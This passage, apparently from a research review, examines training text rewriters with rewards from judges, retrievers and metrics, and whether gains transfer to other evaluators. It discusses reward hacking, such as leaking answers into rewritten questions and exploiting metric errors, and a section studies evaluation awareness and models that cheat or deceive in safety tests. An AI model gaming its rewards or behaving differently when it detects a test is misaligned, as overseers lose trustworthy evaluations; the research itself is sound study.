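Almost all of the extra variation came from grading the retrieval score. But training on the graded score alone was no better than leaving the question unchanged, and it was worse for the first 10 passages. Adding the rubric barely increased the number of useful groups, but it produced the only rewriters that beat the original question. The rubric's content therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra variation it supplied.

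Bansal and colleagues emphasise the improvement of about six points over the hit-or-miss reward. That comparison makes their method look better than it is, because only the training with graded rewards replaced groups in which every reward was the same. Compared with no rewriting, the best gains were 2.09 points for the first 3 passages and 0.62 for the first 10.

The small gains in answer quality described earlier are relative to the retrieval-only reward. With three passages, scores from the two outside judges rose from 0.6369 to as much as 0.6475 (OpenCompass) and from 0.8496 to as much as 0.8639 (Mistral 7B). These results show that the rubric improved the rewriter, but neither judge scored answers based on the original questions, so there is no baseline here for judging whether rewriting improved the answers.

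### Changing the number of retrieved passages

A reward based on the first 10 passages gives credit for an answer in the seventh passage, which is useless to a system that uses only the first three. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained rewriters with one of these cutoffs and tested them with the other.

| Test | Graded retrieval score alone | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 10 passages, tested with 3 | −2.96 | −0.06 to −0.42 |
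| Trained with 3 passages, tested with 10 | −1.06 | −0.81 to −1.07 |

The figures are changes in percentage points compared with a rewriter trained with the right number of passages. In the first test, the rewriter trained only on retrieval found the answer for 68.98% of questions, below the 71.91% for the original wording. The rewriters trained with the rubric lost very little. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is because the rubric scores the query itself, and a clear, specific query is useful however many passages the system reads.

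The second test supports that explanation less well. All the rewriters lost about a point, and those trained with the rubric found the answer for 82.86% to 83.10% of questions, slightly less than the 83.32% for the original wording. The right passage still tended to rank higher with their rewrites than with the original question. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance, though the loss of 2.96 is less likely to be.

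This complicates the case for judging a text only by what it achieves. The retrieval score was closer to the real goal than any judgment of the query itself, but it measured success in only one setting. Judging the query itself made the rewriter less dependent on that setting.

### Prompts and training data

The same approach works for instructions to language models. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. The prompt writer receives ten questions with gpt-oss-20b's answers and whether each was correct, then writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the share of those questions that gpt-oss-20b answers correctly with the new prompt. A program checks the answers, so the reward doesn't need a judge or learned metric.

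The trained writer's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a set of puzzles by an average of 16.8 points. Singhal and colleagues then used the same writer with five other models, showing it each model's mistakes.

| Model that received the prompts | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 |
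| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 |

The gain transferred well to a larger model from the same family but hardly at all to the others. All of these scores come from the same puzzles and the same exact check of the answers, so the difference can't be due to a biased metric. The writer had learned what helps one family of models. A second writer, trained on other problems but also with gpt-oss-20b, wrote a prompt with instructions never to use words such as "probably" and not to lower effort. Instructions like these may help a model that tends to stop thinking too early but do little for one that doesn't.

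Transfer to new tasks was better. On a logic test that none of the writers had trained on, gpt-oss-20b scored 48.4% with a plain prompt, 50.0% with prompts from the untrained writer, and 53.0% to 54.4% with prompts from three trained writers. Not all prompt writers transfer this well. In *TRPrompt* (2025), every method compared lost accuracy on mathematics datasets it had not trained on.

*TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a prompt rewriter for the quality of both the resulting answers and the prompt itself, as scored by language models. On questions from Natural Questions, one rewriter raised accuracy from 56.3% with the plain prompt to 59.2%. Without the score for prompt quality, accuracy reached only 57.2% and the rewriter left its prompts almost unchanged, so judging the text directly helped here too. But GPT-4o-mini supplied part of the reward and was the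 only judge of these answers, so some of the gain may be specific to it.

For summaries of scientific papers, a second rewriter did worse after training. Summaries generated from its prompts scored 3.11 out of 5, down from 3.75 before training and slightly below the 3.18 for the plain prompt. In another run, a rewriter trained for news summaries produced a prompt asking for a "light-hearted, family-friendly joke", and the model wrote jokes unrelated to the articles. Savolainen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the increase in reward may have come from satisfying the criteria for a good prompt, not from better results.

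The real outcome is even harder to reward when the rewritten text is training data, because measuring it would mean training a new model for every set of rewrites. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute reward. Its rewriter rewords worked solutions to maths problems before another copy of the rewriter's base model trains on them. A rewrite gets no reward if its answer is wrong or a judge rejects its reasoning. Otherwise it gets a fixed reward, plus extra for wording that the base model would be likely to produce and for differing from the other rewrites. The idea is that a model forgets less of what it knows when it learns from text that resembles its own.

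The substitute worked fairly well. Training Llama 3.2 3B on the original solutions raised its average maths score from 18.90 to 21.81 but lowered its score on general tests from 45.21 to 37.26. Training on the rewritten solutions raised the maths score slightly less, to 21.12, but the general score fell only to 43.17. The rewriter trained on maths also helped with medical questions, leading to a score of 63.85, against 64.02 for a rewriter trained on medical data. Wang and colleagues tested this transfer to a new subject only with the same base model, so the result doesn't show whether the rewriter would also help a different model.

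### The later system as an evaluator

When a rewriter is rewarded for what its text achieves, the system that uses the text becomes the evaluator, and it can respond to features that have little to do with quality. The clearest evidence comes from *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026), in which the rewriter changes the documents in a search engine's collection, not the queries. The reward is how much the search results improve when one rewritten document replaces the original. For example, moving the right document from second place to first raises the score for that query from 0.63 to 1. The reward falls if the new version starts to appear in searches where it doesn't belong.

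In one experiment, Uzan and colleagues trained two rewriters to turn pages of PDF documents into text descriptions, one with a small Qwen search model and the other with a small OpenAI search model. They then tested both rewriters with four search models. The scores, out of 100, measure how close the relevant pages are to the top of the first five results.

| Rewriter | Qwen small | Qwen large | OpenAI small | OpenAI large |
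|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.53 | 56.25 | 53.33 | 57.03 |
| Trained with Qwen small | 57.35 | 57.65 | 52.19 | 57.74 |
| Trained with OpenAI small | 51.52 | 55.95 | 57.65 | 58.56 |

Each rewriter gained between four and five points with the search model used in training. With the larger model from the same family, the transfer ratio was about 0.29 for Qwen and 0.35 for OpenAI. With the other company's models, three of the four results were losses. Success was measured the same way throughout, so the gains were specific to the search model.

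This transfer is much weaker than what Lyu and colleagues found in translation, likely because a confusing phrase hinders most translation systems, while a document's rank depends on how a particular search model represents it and all the documents it competes with. Yuan and colleagues showed that two search engines can need nearly opposite kinds of query. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) therefore recommends training a separate rewriter for each engine.

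*Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) offers some evidence that a rewriter's gains can transfer to other search engines. It trained a query rewriter with the keyword-matching engine BM25, then used it with two neural search engines. On one dataset, both neural engines found more of the right passages than BM25 did. But a neural engine may do better there with any reasonable query, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rewriter's gain transferred.

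The measure of success can also be flawed. A program can check the answer to a puzzle exactly, but not the quality of a translation, so RLSR still needs a learned metric. The rewriter can still exploit that metric's known weaknesses, such as accepting a translation in the wrong language. This should be harder, though not impossible, because the rewriter affects the score only indirectly, by changing the source text.

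Even an exact measure can reward a rewriter for doing the wrong task. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), a model rewrites questions in many languages and earns a reward when a second model answers correctly. The easiest way to earn it might be to solve the problem and put the answer in the rewritten question. The instructions forbid this, but the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it does not penalise a rewriter that learns to ignore them.

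Strange wording in a search query or a prompt does little harm if it works, because nobody needs to enjoy reading it. The same is true of a rewritten document if the search engine stores it but shows people the original. Strange wording would do more harm if people read the rewritten document, because the reward that Uzan and colleagues use depends only on search rankings, not on whether the new version is accurate.

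Patients are the ones who use a patient leaflet, so the reward for rewriting one would be how well they understand it. But no developer can test thousands of rewrites on patients at every stage of training. A language model could answer questions about the leaflet in their place, though it might answer correctly from a text that patients can't follow, or from what it already knows about the medicine.

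## When agreement between evaluators predicts transfer

The relaxed view depends on the assumption that if two evaluators usually agree, a rewriter that improves on one should also improve on the other. The sceptical view rejects this assumption. Whether it holds depends largely on how well the evaluators agree about rewrites of the same document, because reinforcement learning depends on the choice among those rewrites. Two evaluators can agree closely about which of a thousand documents are easy to read, but hardly at all about which of eight rewrites of one document is the easiest.

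### A formula for the transfer ratio

Consider all the rewrites that the starting model might produce for one source text. Let T be the true amount of the property in a rewrite, such as how simple it is. The training reward is P = T + a, where a is the training evaluator's error on that rewrite. A held-out evaluator gives E = T + b, where b is its error. Suppose that T, a and b are each normally distributed over the rewrites.

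Training with a KL penalty looks for the model with the highest average P after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each rewrite by exp(P/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With Gaussian scores, this moves the averages but leaves the spread unchanged. The average of P rises by Var(P)/β and the average of E rises by Cov(P, E)/β. Dividing one gain by the other gives

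transfer ratio = Cov(P, E) / Var(P)

This ratio is the slope of the line that best predicts E from P among rewrites of the same text. Because β cancels out, the ratio is the same after light training as after heavy training.

If the errors are independent of T and of each other, the covariance is Var(T), and the ratio becomes Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(a)). Gao and colleagues gave this result for random error in a proxy. The held-out evaluator's error b does not appear in the ratio, so independent error in that evaluator doesn't reduce the average gain, though it makes the gain harder to detect.

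### Close agreement with little transfer

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose documents differ widely in simplicity, so T has a variance of 4 across documents. Rewrites of one document are much more alike, so T has a variance of only 0.04 among them. The errors a and b are independent, and each has a variance of 0.36 from rewrite to rewrite.

| | All texts together | Rewrites of one text |
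|---|---|---|
| Variance of T | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance of P, and also of E | 4.40 | 0.40 |
| Covariance of P and E | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| Correlation of P and E | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The transfer ratio is 0.04 / 0.40, or 0.10, even though the correlation is 0.92, which would be excellent in a validation study. With β at 0.4, training raises the reward by 1 point and the held-out score by 0.1 points.

True simplicity, T, also rises by only a tenth of a point. Training on T itself, with the same KL divergence, would have raised it by about 0.32, so this very noisy reward achieves about a third of the possible improvement. A low transfer ratio means that most of the rise in the reward doesn't reflect a rise in T, but the improvement in T can still be worth having.

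Now suppose that the two evaluators make similar mistakes, so that a and b have a covariance of 0.32. Among rewrites of one text, the covariance of P and E becomes 0.04 + 0.32, or 0.36, and the transfer ratio rises to 0.90. True simplicity still gains only 0.10 for each point of reward, so almost nine tenths of the gain on the held-out evaluator is shared error. COMET and BLEURT are a real pair that shares some mistakes. The correlation over all texts is little help in detecting the problem, since it only rises from 0.92 to 0.99.

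Developers should measure how well evaluators agree on rewrites of the same text, because agreement over a varied collection mostly reflects differences between documents. A gain that transfers to a similar evaluator does not prove that the text has improved.

Real judges show the same gap between the two kinds of agreement, but it is smaller. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.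 In the Gaussian model, Landesberg's figures imply a transfer ratio of about 0.4.

Some of that weakness came from GPT-5's coarse scoring. It used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg had it compare the two answers directly, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. A few hundred very easy pairs inflated both improvement figures. GPT-5 could often pick the better answer even when it gave both the same score. Landesberg tested selection among finished answers, not training, but ties would also weaken GRPO's signal.

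Translation metrics have a similar problem. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* that the usual correlation with human ratings mainly tests whether a metric can separate good pairs of source and translation from bad ones. They found current metrics insensitive to the finer differences in quality that matter when choosing among several translations of one sentence.

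### Where the formula fails

The Gaussian model can't produce overoptimisation because its transfer ratio is constant, so a held-out score that rises at first keeps rising. Yet Gao and colleagues saw scores rise and then fall. A covariance measured before training reflects typical outputs and little about those that are rare at first but common later, such as the wrong-language translations that MetricX rewarded.

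The formula can also be too pessimistic. It treats each source text separately, as if training could find the highest-scoring rewrite of each one, but a rewriter learns habits that it applies to many texts. If a judge overrates one rewrite because of some peculiarity of its source, the rewriter may have no general habit to learn from the mistake. And if the judge's error changes at random each time it scores the same rewrite, the errors largely average out, as in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues. The variance of *a* should therefore include only errors that recur. The most dangerous of these favour the same habit, such as padding, on every text.

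A Gaussian score also has no maximum, but most real scores do. An evaluator that already gives the starting model 96 out of 100 can raise that score by at most four points, however much the model improves.

### Five scorers and the same answers

Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, shows how much this limit can matter. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5 7B to solve maths and coding problems, not to rewrite text, then had several scorers grade the same saved answers. Any disagreement about a model must therefore come from the scorers and not from differences between samples of answers.

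The maths experiments used five scorers, each of which also served as a training reward. One checked whether the final answer matched the reference exactly. Two used algebra software to accept equivalent answers, one with a small numerical tolerance. The other two were LLM judges, a strong one with 72 billion parameters and a weak one with 7 billion, which was the same model that training started from. Each scorer's result was the share of problems for which it accepted at least one of 32 answers.

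Before training, the five scores ranged from 61.5% to 64.7%. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, of five of the seven trained models under three of the scorers.

| Training reward | Exact match | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, run 1 | 33.04 | 33.10 | 33.21 |
| Exact match, run 2 | 29.25 | 29.41 | 29.63 |
| Exact match, run 3 | 29.03 | 29.25 | 29.36 |
| Strong judge | 32.93 | 33.10 | 32.93 |
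| Weak judge | 32.93 | 33.21 | 33.04 |

Across all seven models and five scorers, gains ranged from 28 to 33 points, and the scorers never differed by more than 1.1 points on the same model. The model trained with the weak judge gained 33.04 points according to that judge and 32.93 according to exact match, so the transfer ratio is almost exactly 1. Gains varied more with the random seed than with the scorer. The three runs that used exact match as the reward differed only in seed, but their gains differed by four points.

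This case is about as favourable to transfer as one could design, because a maths answer is right or wrong and every scorer had the reference answer. The judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* did not have the reference answer, and accuracy there did not improve. Scores also had room to rise by about 35 points or more under every scorer. That room depends on the model as well as the subject. The strong judge gave Llama 3.1 8B 95.2% on maths before any training, so the same test could have shown very little improvement in that model.

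The coding results were much less clear. Only the two judges' scores were usable, and these were already about 96% and 95% for the starting model.

| Training reward | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 95.96% | 95.49% |
| Strong judge, run 1 | 96.67% (+0.71) | 95.96% (+0.48) |
| Strong judge, run 2 | 96.67% (+0.71) | 96.91% (+1.43) |
| Weak judge | 96.20% (+0.24) | 96.20% (+0.71) |

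There were 421 problems, so each is worth 0.24 points and the gains amount to between one and six extra problems. The strong judge gives the same gain to both runs trained with its own rewards, while the weak judge gives one of them three times the gain of the other. Fetanat had not kept the judges' verdicts on individual problems and so could not calculate how much of each difference might be chance. The study therefore leaves open whether training improved the model's code at all. Because all six differences are positive, a developer who looked at only one run and one judge might report a success.

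Counting a problem as solved after one success in 32 attempts quickly leaves little room for improvement. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers, independently each time, it will accept at least one of 32 bad answers 97% of the time, so even a problem that the model can't solve will usually count as solved. With a single attempt, the judges' starting scores were only 84.0% and 81.4%, which left more room for improvement, and the gains ran from 0.8 to 1.5 points. However, these results still come from only two judges, which are related.

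Running the programs did not settle the matter. An audit found that Fetanat's testing program had never run some of the tests and had given full credit to some partly correct code. Fetanat dropped the three models trained on the resulting faulty rewards and withheld the test results for the others.

A repaired version did produce results for two untrained models, but they revealed a different problem. The strong judge accepted at least one of Qwen's 32 answers for 96% of the problems, but only 43% had an answer that passed the tests. Nearly all of this gap came from one benchmark, MBPP, whose tests call a function by a name that the prompts did not mention. Adding the name raised Qwen's success rate on that benchmark from 12.5% to 79.4%, with 128 attempts per problem. On the other benchmark, HumanEval, whose prompts give the name, the judge's scores for the two models were only about 5 to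 9 points above the test results. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the missing function names, though the judge was also somewhat lenient.

### Judge accuracy and the trained model

Before training, a developer can't compare gains and usually has to choose a judge by its accuracy. In the Gaussian model, a reward's accuracy determines how much of its gain carries over to the true property. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives this relationship and solves it numerically, though it also has a short formula. If a reward picks the better of two outputs with probability A, each point gained on the reward brings sin²(π(A − 0.5)) points of the true property. That is about 0.10 points at 60% accuracy, 0.35 at 70%, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%. The reward in the invented example above would pick the better of two rewrites about 60% of the time.

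In experiments, Wen and colleagues found a looser connection between a proxy's accuracy and the gain from optimising it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the "true" evaluator and the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they divided the true gain from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true evaluator directly. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 when they chose the best of several answers and 0.61 when they trained with PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. Stronger selection did almost no harm under one true evaluator, but under another it lowered the true score with nearly every proxy.

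These correlations may be higher than a developer should expect. All ten reward models started from the same language model and differed only in their mislabelled data, while real judges also differ in design, training and prompts.

The correlation also depended on the choice of test pairs. A proxy's accuracy at telling very good answers from middling ones better predicted results with PPO, while its accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones better predicted results when choosing the best of several answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO pushes the model further, so most of the comparisons it involves are between good answers. Testing each reward model on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.64 to at most 0.69.

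Part of the remaining gap may come from how finely a judge scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on medical and science questions, using judges that marked each rubric criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0–10 ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they did so in seven of eight, even though they matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false verdicts did. Four of those seven gains were smaller than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is not strong evidence for ratings in general.

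The ratings probably helped by producing fewer ties. If six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and GRPO can't learn which of the six top answers is best. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings that Zhang and colleagues examined. Accuracy also mattered. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight.

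Xie and colleagues' larger probe was more accurate but trained a worse model, which is consistent with this. Accuracy helps rule out very poor judges, but it is too imprecise to choose between good ones.

### Why a gain may fail to transfer

When a gain on the training reward doesn't appear on a held-out evaluator, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happens | Example |
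|---|---|---|
| Too little headroom | The held-out evaluator already gives the starting model nearly full marks | The two judges of code in Fetanat |
| Noise | Chance differences between runs, texts or verdicts are as large as the gain | The instruction-following model of Rao and Callison-Burch, whose gain under a second judge could have been zero |
| Different properties under one name | The evaluators respond to different features of the text | Tests that require a function name the prompt never gives |
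| Evaluator-specific errors | Training exploits a mistake that the held-out evaluator doesn't make | Translations in the wrong language, which MetricX accepts |
| A proxy that barely moved | The training reward hardly rose, so there was little gain to transfer | A rewriter that mostly copies its source |

Only evaluator-specific errors mean the gain was false. If the held-out evaluator has too little headroom or too much noise, it may fail to detect a real improvement. If the evaluators measure different properties, both can be right. More than one explanation can apply at once. In the coding results, for example, the judges had little headroom and the differences were small enough to be noise.

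Changing a single word in a judge's prompt can change what the judge measures. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked 7-billion-parameter language models to choose between a short story and a copy with its words in random order. Every model reliably chose the real story when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", the base models still did, but none of the versions with further training did, and one preferred the scrambled copy 87% of the time. A developer who rewarded "better" stories and then used such a judge to test for "more creative" ones might find no transfer, even if the stories had improved in both respects. Larger judges may handle the word "creative" better.

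In the same experiment, further training made the models' own stories more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether it also made the models prefer predictable stories as judges, an evaluator-specific error that many people expect. They found hardly any such change, though with only ten story prompts they could not rule out a small one. The trained judges did become more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared.

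### An example: making safety tests look like real use

Rewriting safety tests is a good example of different properties under one name. Developers test whether a model will deceive people or cheat, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. One response is to rewrite the test so that it looks like an ordinary request. The property is then realism, and there are three common ways to estimate it:

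- **A probe** predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model is processing a test or a real request.
- **The model's own remarks** show awareness when it writes that it may be in a test. An LLM judge usually looks for them.
- **A judge's comparison** puts a test transcript beside a real one and has a language model pick out the test.

The comparison has an advantage over counting a model's remarks about being tested, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) therefore uses the tested model as the judge.

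These measures can agree when a test changes a lot. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied tests in which one AI system invents a coding task to see whether another will cheat. They gave the first system real instructions, tools and code to work with. A judge comparing test transcripts with real ones then mistook the test for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The tested model also made fewer remarks about tests, and a judge rated the transcripts more realistic on a scale from 0 to 10. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

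*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports similar agreement for GPT-5.2. It compares simulated use, ordinary use and traditional tests on three measures of awareness. On all three, the rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use, while the rates in traditional tests were much higher.

The result also depends on which transcripts the judge compares. Kissane and colleagues used everyday coding sessions as one set of real transcripts, and a judge could do well on that set by labeling any high-stakes situation a test. When the judge compared real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick harmful requests from real users as the tests. A rewriter trained on this measure might learn to make a test less dangerous instead of more realistic.

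The agreement largely disappears for individual prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty. They scored each prompt with a probe and used GPT-5.4 to look for remarks about tests in the answers. Both measures rose when two of the models were fine-tuned. But across individual prompts, the correlation between the measures was at most 0.19 in each model, and for most models it was no higher than when a random direction replaced the probe. One reason may be that at least 94% of each model's answers contained no such remark, so the GPT-5.4 measure varied very little between prompts.

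Whether rewriting a prompt appears to hide a test can depend on the measure used. In an experiment from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 2 9B had to identify which prompts came from a test-like setting. Rewriting the prompts cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts could still separate the two kinds almost perfectly. Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures across up to 37 models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant.

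A probe may also respond to a prompt's format rather than its realism. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a language model to turn real users' questions into multiple-choice questions and other standard test formats. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, classified 94.5% of these reformatted questions as tests, but none of the test prompts written as conversation. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data reduced the error on the reformatted questions to 7.2%, and the probe then recognised all the conversational tests. The new probe may partly have learned to recognise the datasets, since the prompts used to train and score it came from the same four sources.

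*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to choose between rewrites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each of 371 role-playing prompts, and the study kept the one that the probe scored as most like real use. Claude's instructions were to remove lists, labels and other formatting, the same features a format-sensitive probe would respond to.

Even with this selection, the proxy, the average probe score, rose only from 0.056 to 0.073. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a 30% increase, but the new average is still below 0.103, the threshold for counting a prompt as realistic. The share of prompts above that threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so the probe still classified nearly three quarters of them as tests.

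The tested models' behaviour changed much more, with deceptive answers falling by about 25 percentage points on average. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the more realistic prompts, and they checked by hand that every rewrite kept the original intent. But some of the published examples change the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and must answer the manager's question. In the rewrite, the employee asks the model what to tell the manager. Claude invented a technical problem when playing the employee, but recommended honesty when giving advice. A model can play a liar in a story and still advise a real person to tell the truth, so the fall in deception may have had little to do with realism.

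## How to check a reward before and during training

A probe that responds to a prompt's format can look like a good measure of realism until someone changes the format. Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests, and their way of detecting it also works for rewards. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. A valid score should agree with scores for the same trait from a different method (convergent validity) and agree less with scores for other traits (discriminant validity).

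One of their examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test was unreliable, which alone would have limited that correlation to about 0.48. Even so, the ratings seem to have captured a general impression of each child more than either trait.

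An LLM judge can form a general impression too. Suppose a judge and a group of readers both score rewrites for simplicity and fluency. The table shows invented correlations between these scores among rewrites of the same text.

| | Judge: simplicity | Judge: fluency | Readers: simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fluency | 0.75 | – | – |
| Readers: simplicity | 0.40 | 0.35 | – |
| Readers: fluency | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

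The judge's and readers' scores correlate moderately for the same property (0.40 and 0.45) and slightly less across properties (0.35 and 0.30). But the judge's two scores correlate at 0.75, so a rewriter could earn much of its reward for simplicity just by becoming more fluent. Campbell and Fiske would also want both same-property correlations to exceed 0.75, though they found that psychological tests rarely meet this standard.

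The two methods also have to be very different. Campbell and Fiske count agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and only agreement between very different ones as evidence of validity. Two language models applying the same rubric are closer to the first case. If the reward measures simplicity, it would be more informative to compare its scores with whether readers can answer questions about the text.

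Even agreement with human labels can be misleading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tried to predict the labels in five public datasets from surface features such as length and formatting. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, these features alone predicted 67.4% of people's choices between two answers. A judge that matches 70% of those choices is therefore only slightly better than a predictor that ignores what the answers say.

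### Rewriting twice to isolate one attribute

A correlation doesn't show which feature of a text an evaluator responds to. If the long answers in a collection also contain fewer typos, a reward model that dislikes typos will appear to like length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, separate the two by editing the texts. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a text and note whether it has the attribute, such as being long.
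2. Have a language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model reverse it back.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.

The average difference over many texts is the estimated effect. Write R for the reward, y for the original text, and Re(y, 1) or Re(y, 0) for a rewrite with or without the attribute. The difference for one text is then

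R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute, and

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

The comparison is between two rewritten texts, so the original's score is never used. Language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite, and comparing an original with one rewrite would measure the effect of the tidying as well as the effect of the attribute. When both texts are rewrites, the effects of tidying tend to cancel.

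One of the published examples is a short answer about video games, written without capital letters. It scored 0.117, a longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length raised the score by 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites suggests an effect of only about 0.007. Roughly four fifths of the apparent benefit therefore came from something else, probably the better grammar.

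Reber and colleagues also tested RATE on an effect that should be close to zero, the effect of an opening vowel on a reward model's score for a film review. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero however many typos they added, while the estimates from the original texts and from single rewrites became increasingly negative.

Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found that length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of long and short answers indicated. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Training can still lengthen answers even when the evaluator doesn't favour length itself. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a rubric, its medical answers nearly tripled in length because longer answers had room to meet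 more criteria.

RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute. The first assumption could fail if the model adds facts when asked to lengthen a text but removes none when asked to shorten it. The method also needs an attribute that a rewriter can change cleanly. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

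### Changes of wording that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models rank answers the same way when the wording or format changes. It took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and altered them in 28 ways that should not affect which is better, such as paraphrasing both answers or adding typos to both. Accuracy often fell sharply for the ten reward models tested, sometimes to below chance.

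The maths pairs show how this weakness can go unnoticed in a benchmark. Every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The classifier that had been most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

They then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two scores. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a reward model trained in the usual way.

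| Type of prompt | Original pairs, usual training | Original pairs, with paraphrases | Altered pairs, usual training | Altered pairs, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Altering the pairs lowered the new model's accuracy on difficult chat by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 points before. About half of this improvement, which Wu and colleagues emphasise, arose because the new model did worse on the original pairs. On altered pairs, accuracy rose by three to four points in three categories and fell in the fourth. These gains are useful, and they extended to alterations that were not paraphrases, but the reward model's accuracy was still easy to disrupt.

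The new reward model was also better at choosing among answers. When each of the two reward models picked the best of 64 answers, Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the new model's pick in up to 59% of cases. Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have shared some preferences with the new reward model.

A developer can't use these tests unchanged for a rewriter, because the rewriter is often meant to change the wording. A fair test of a simplicity reward would change people's names or the layout without changing the difficulty.

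### Searching for biases automatically

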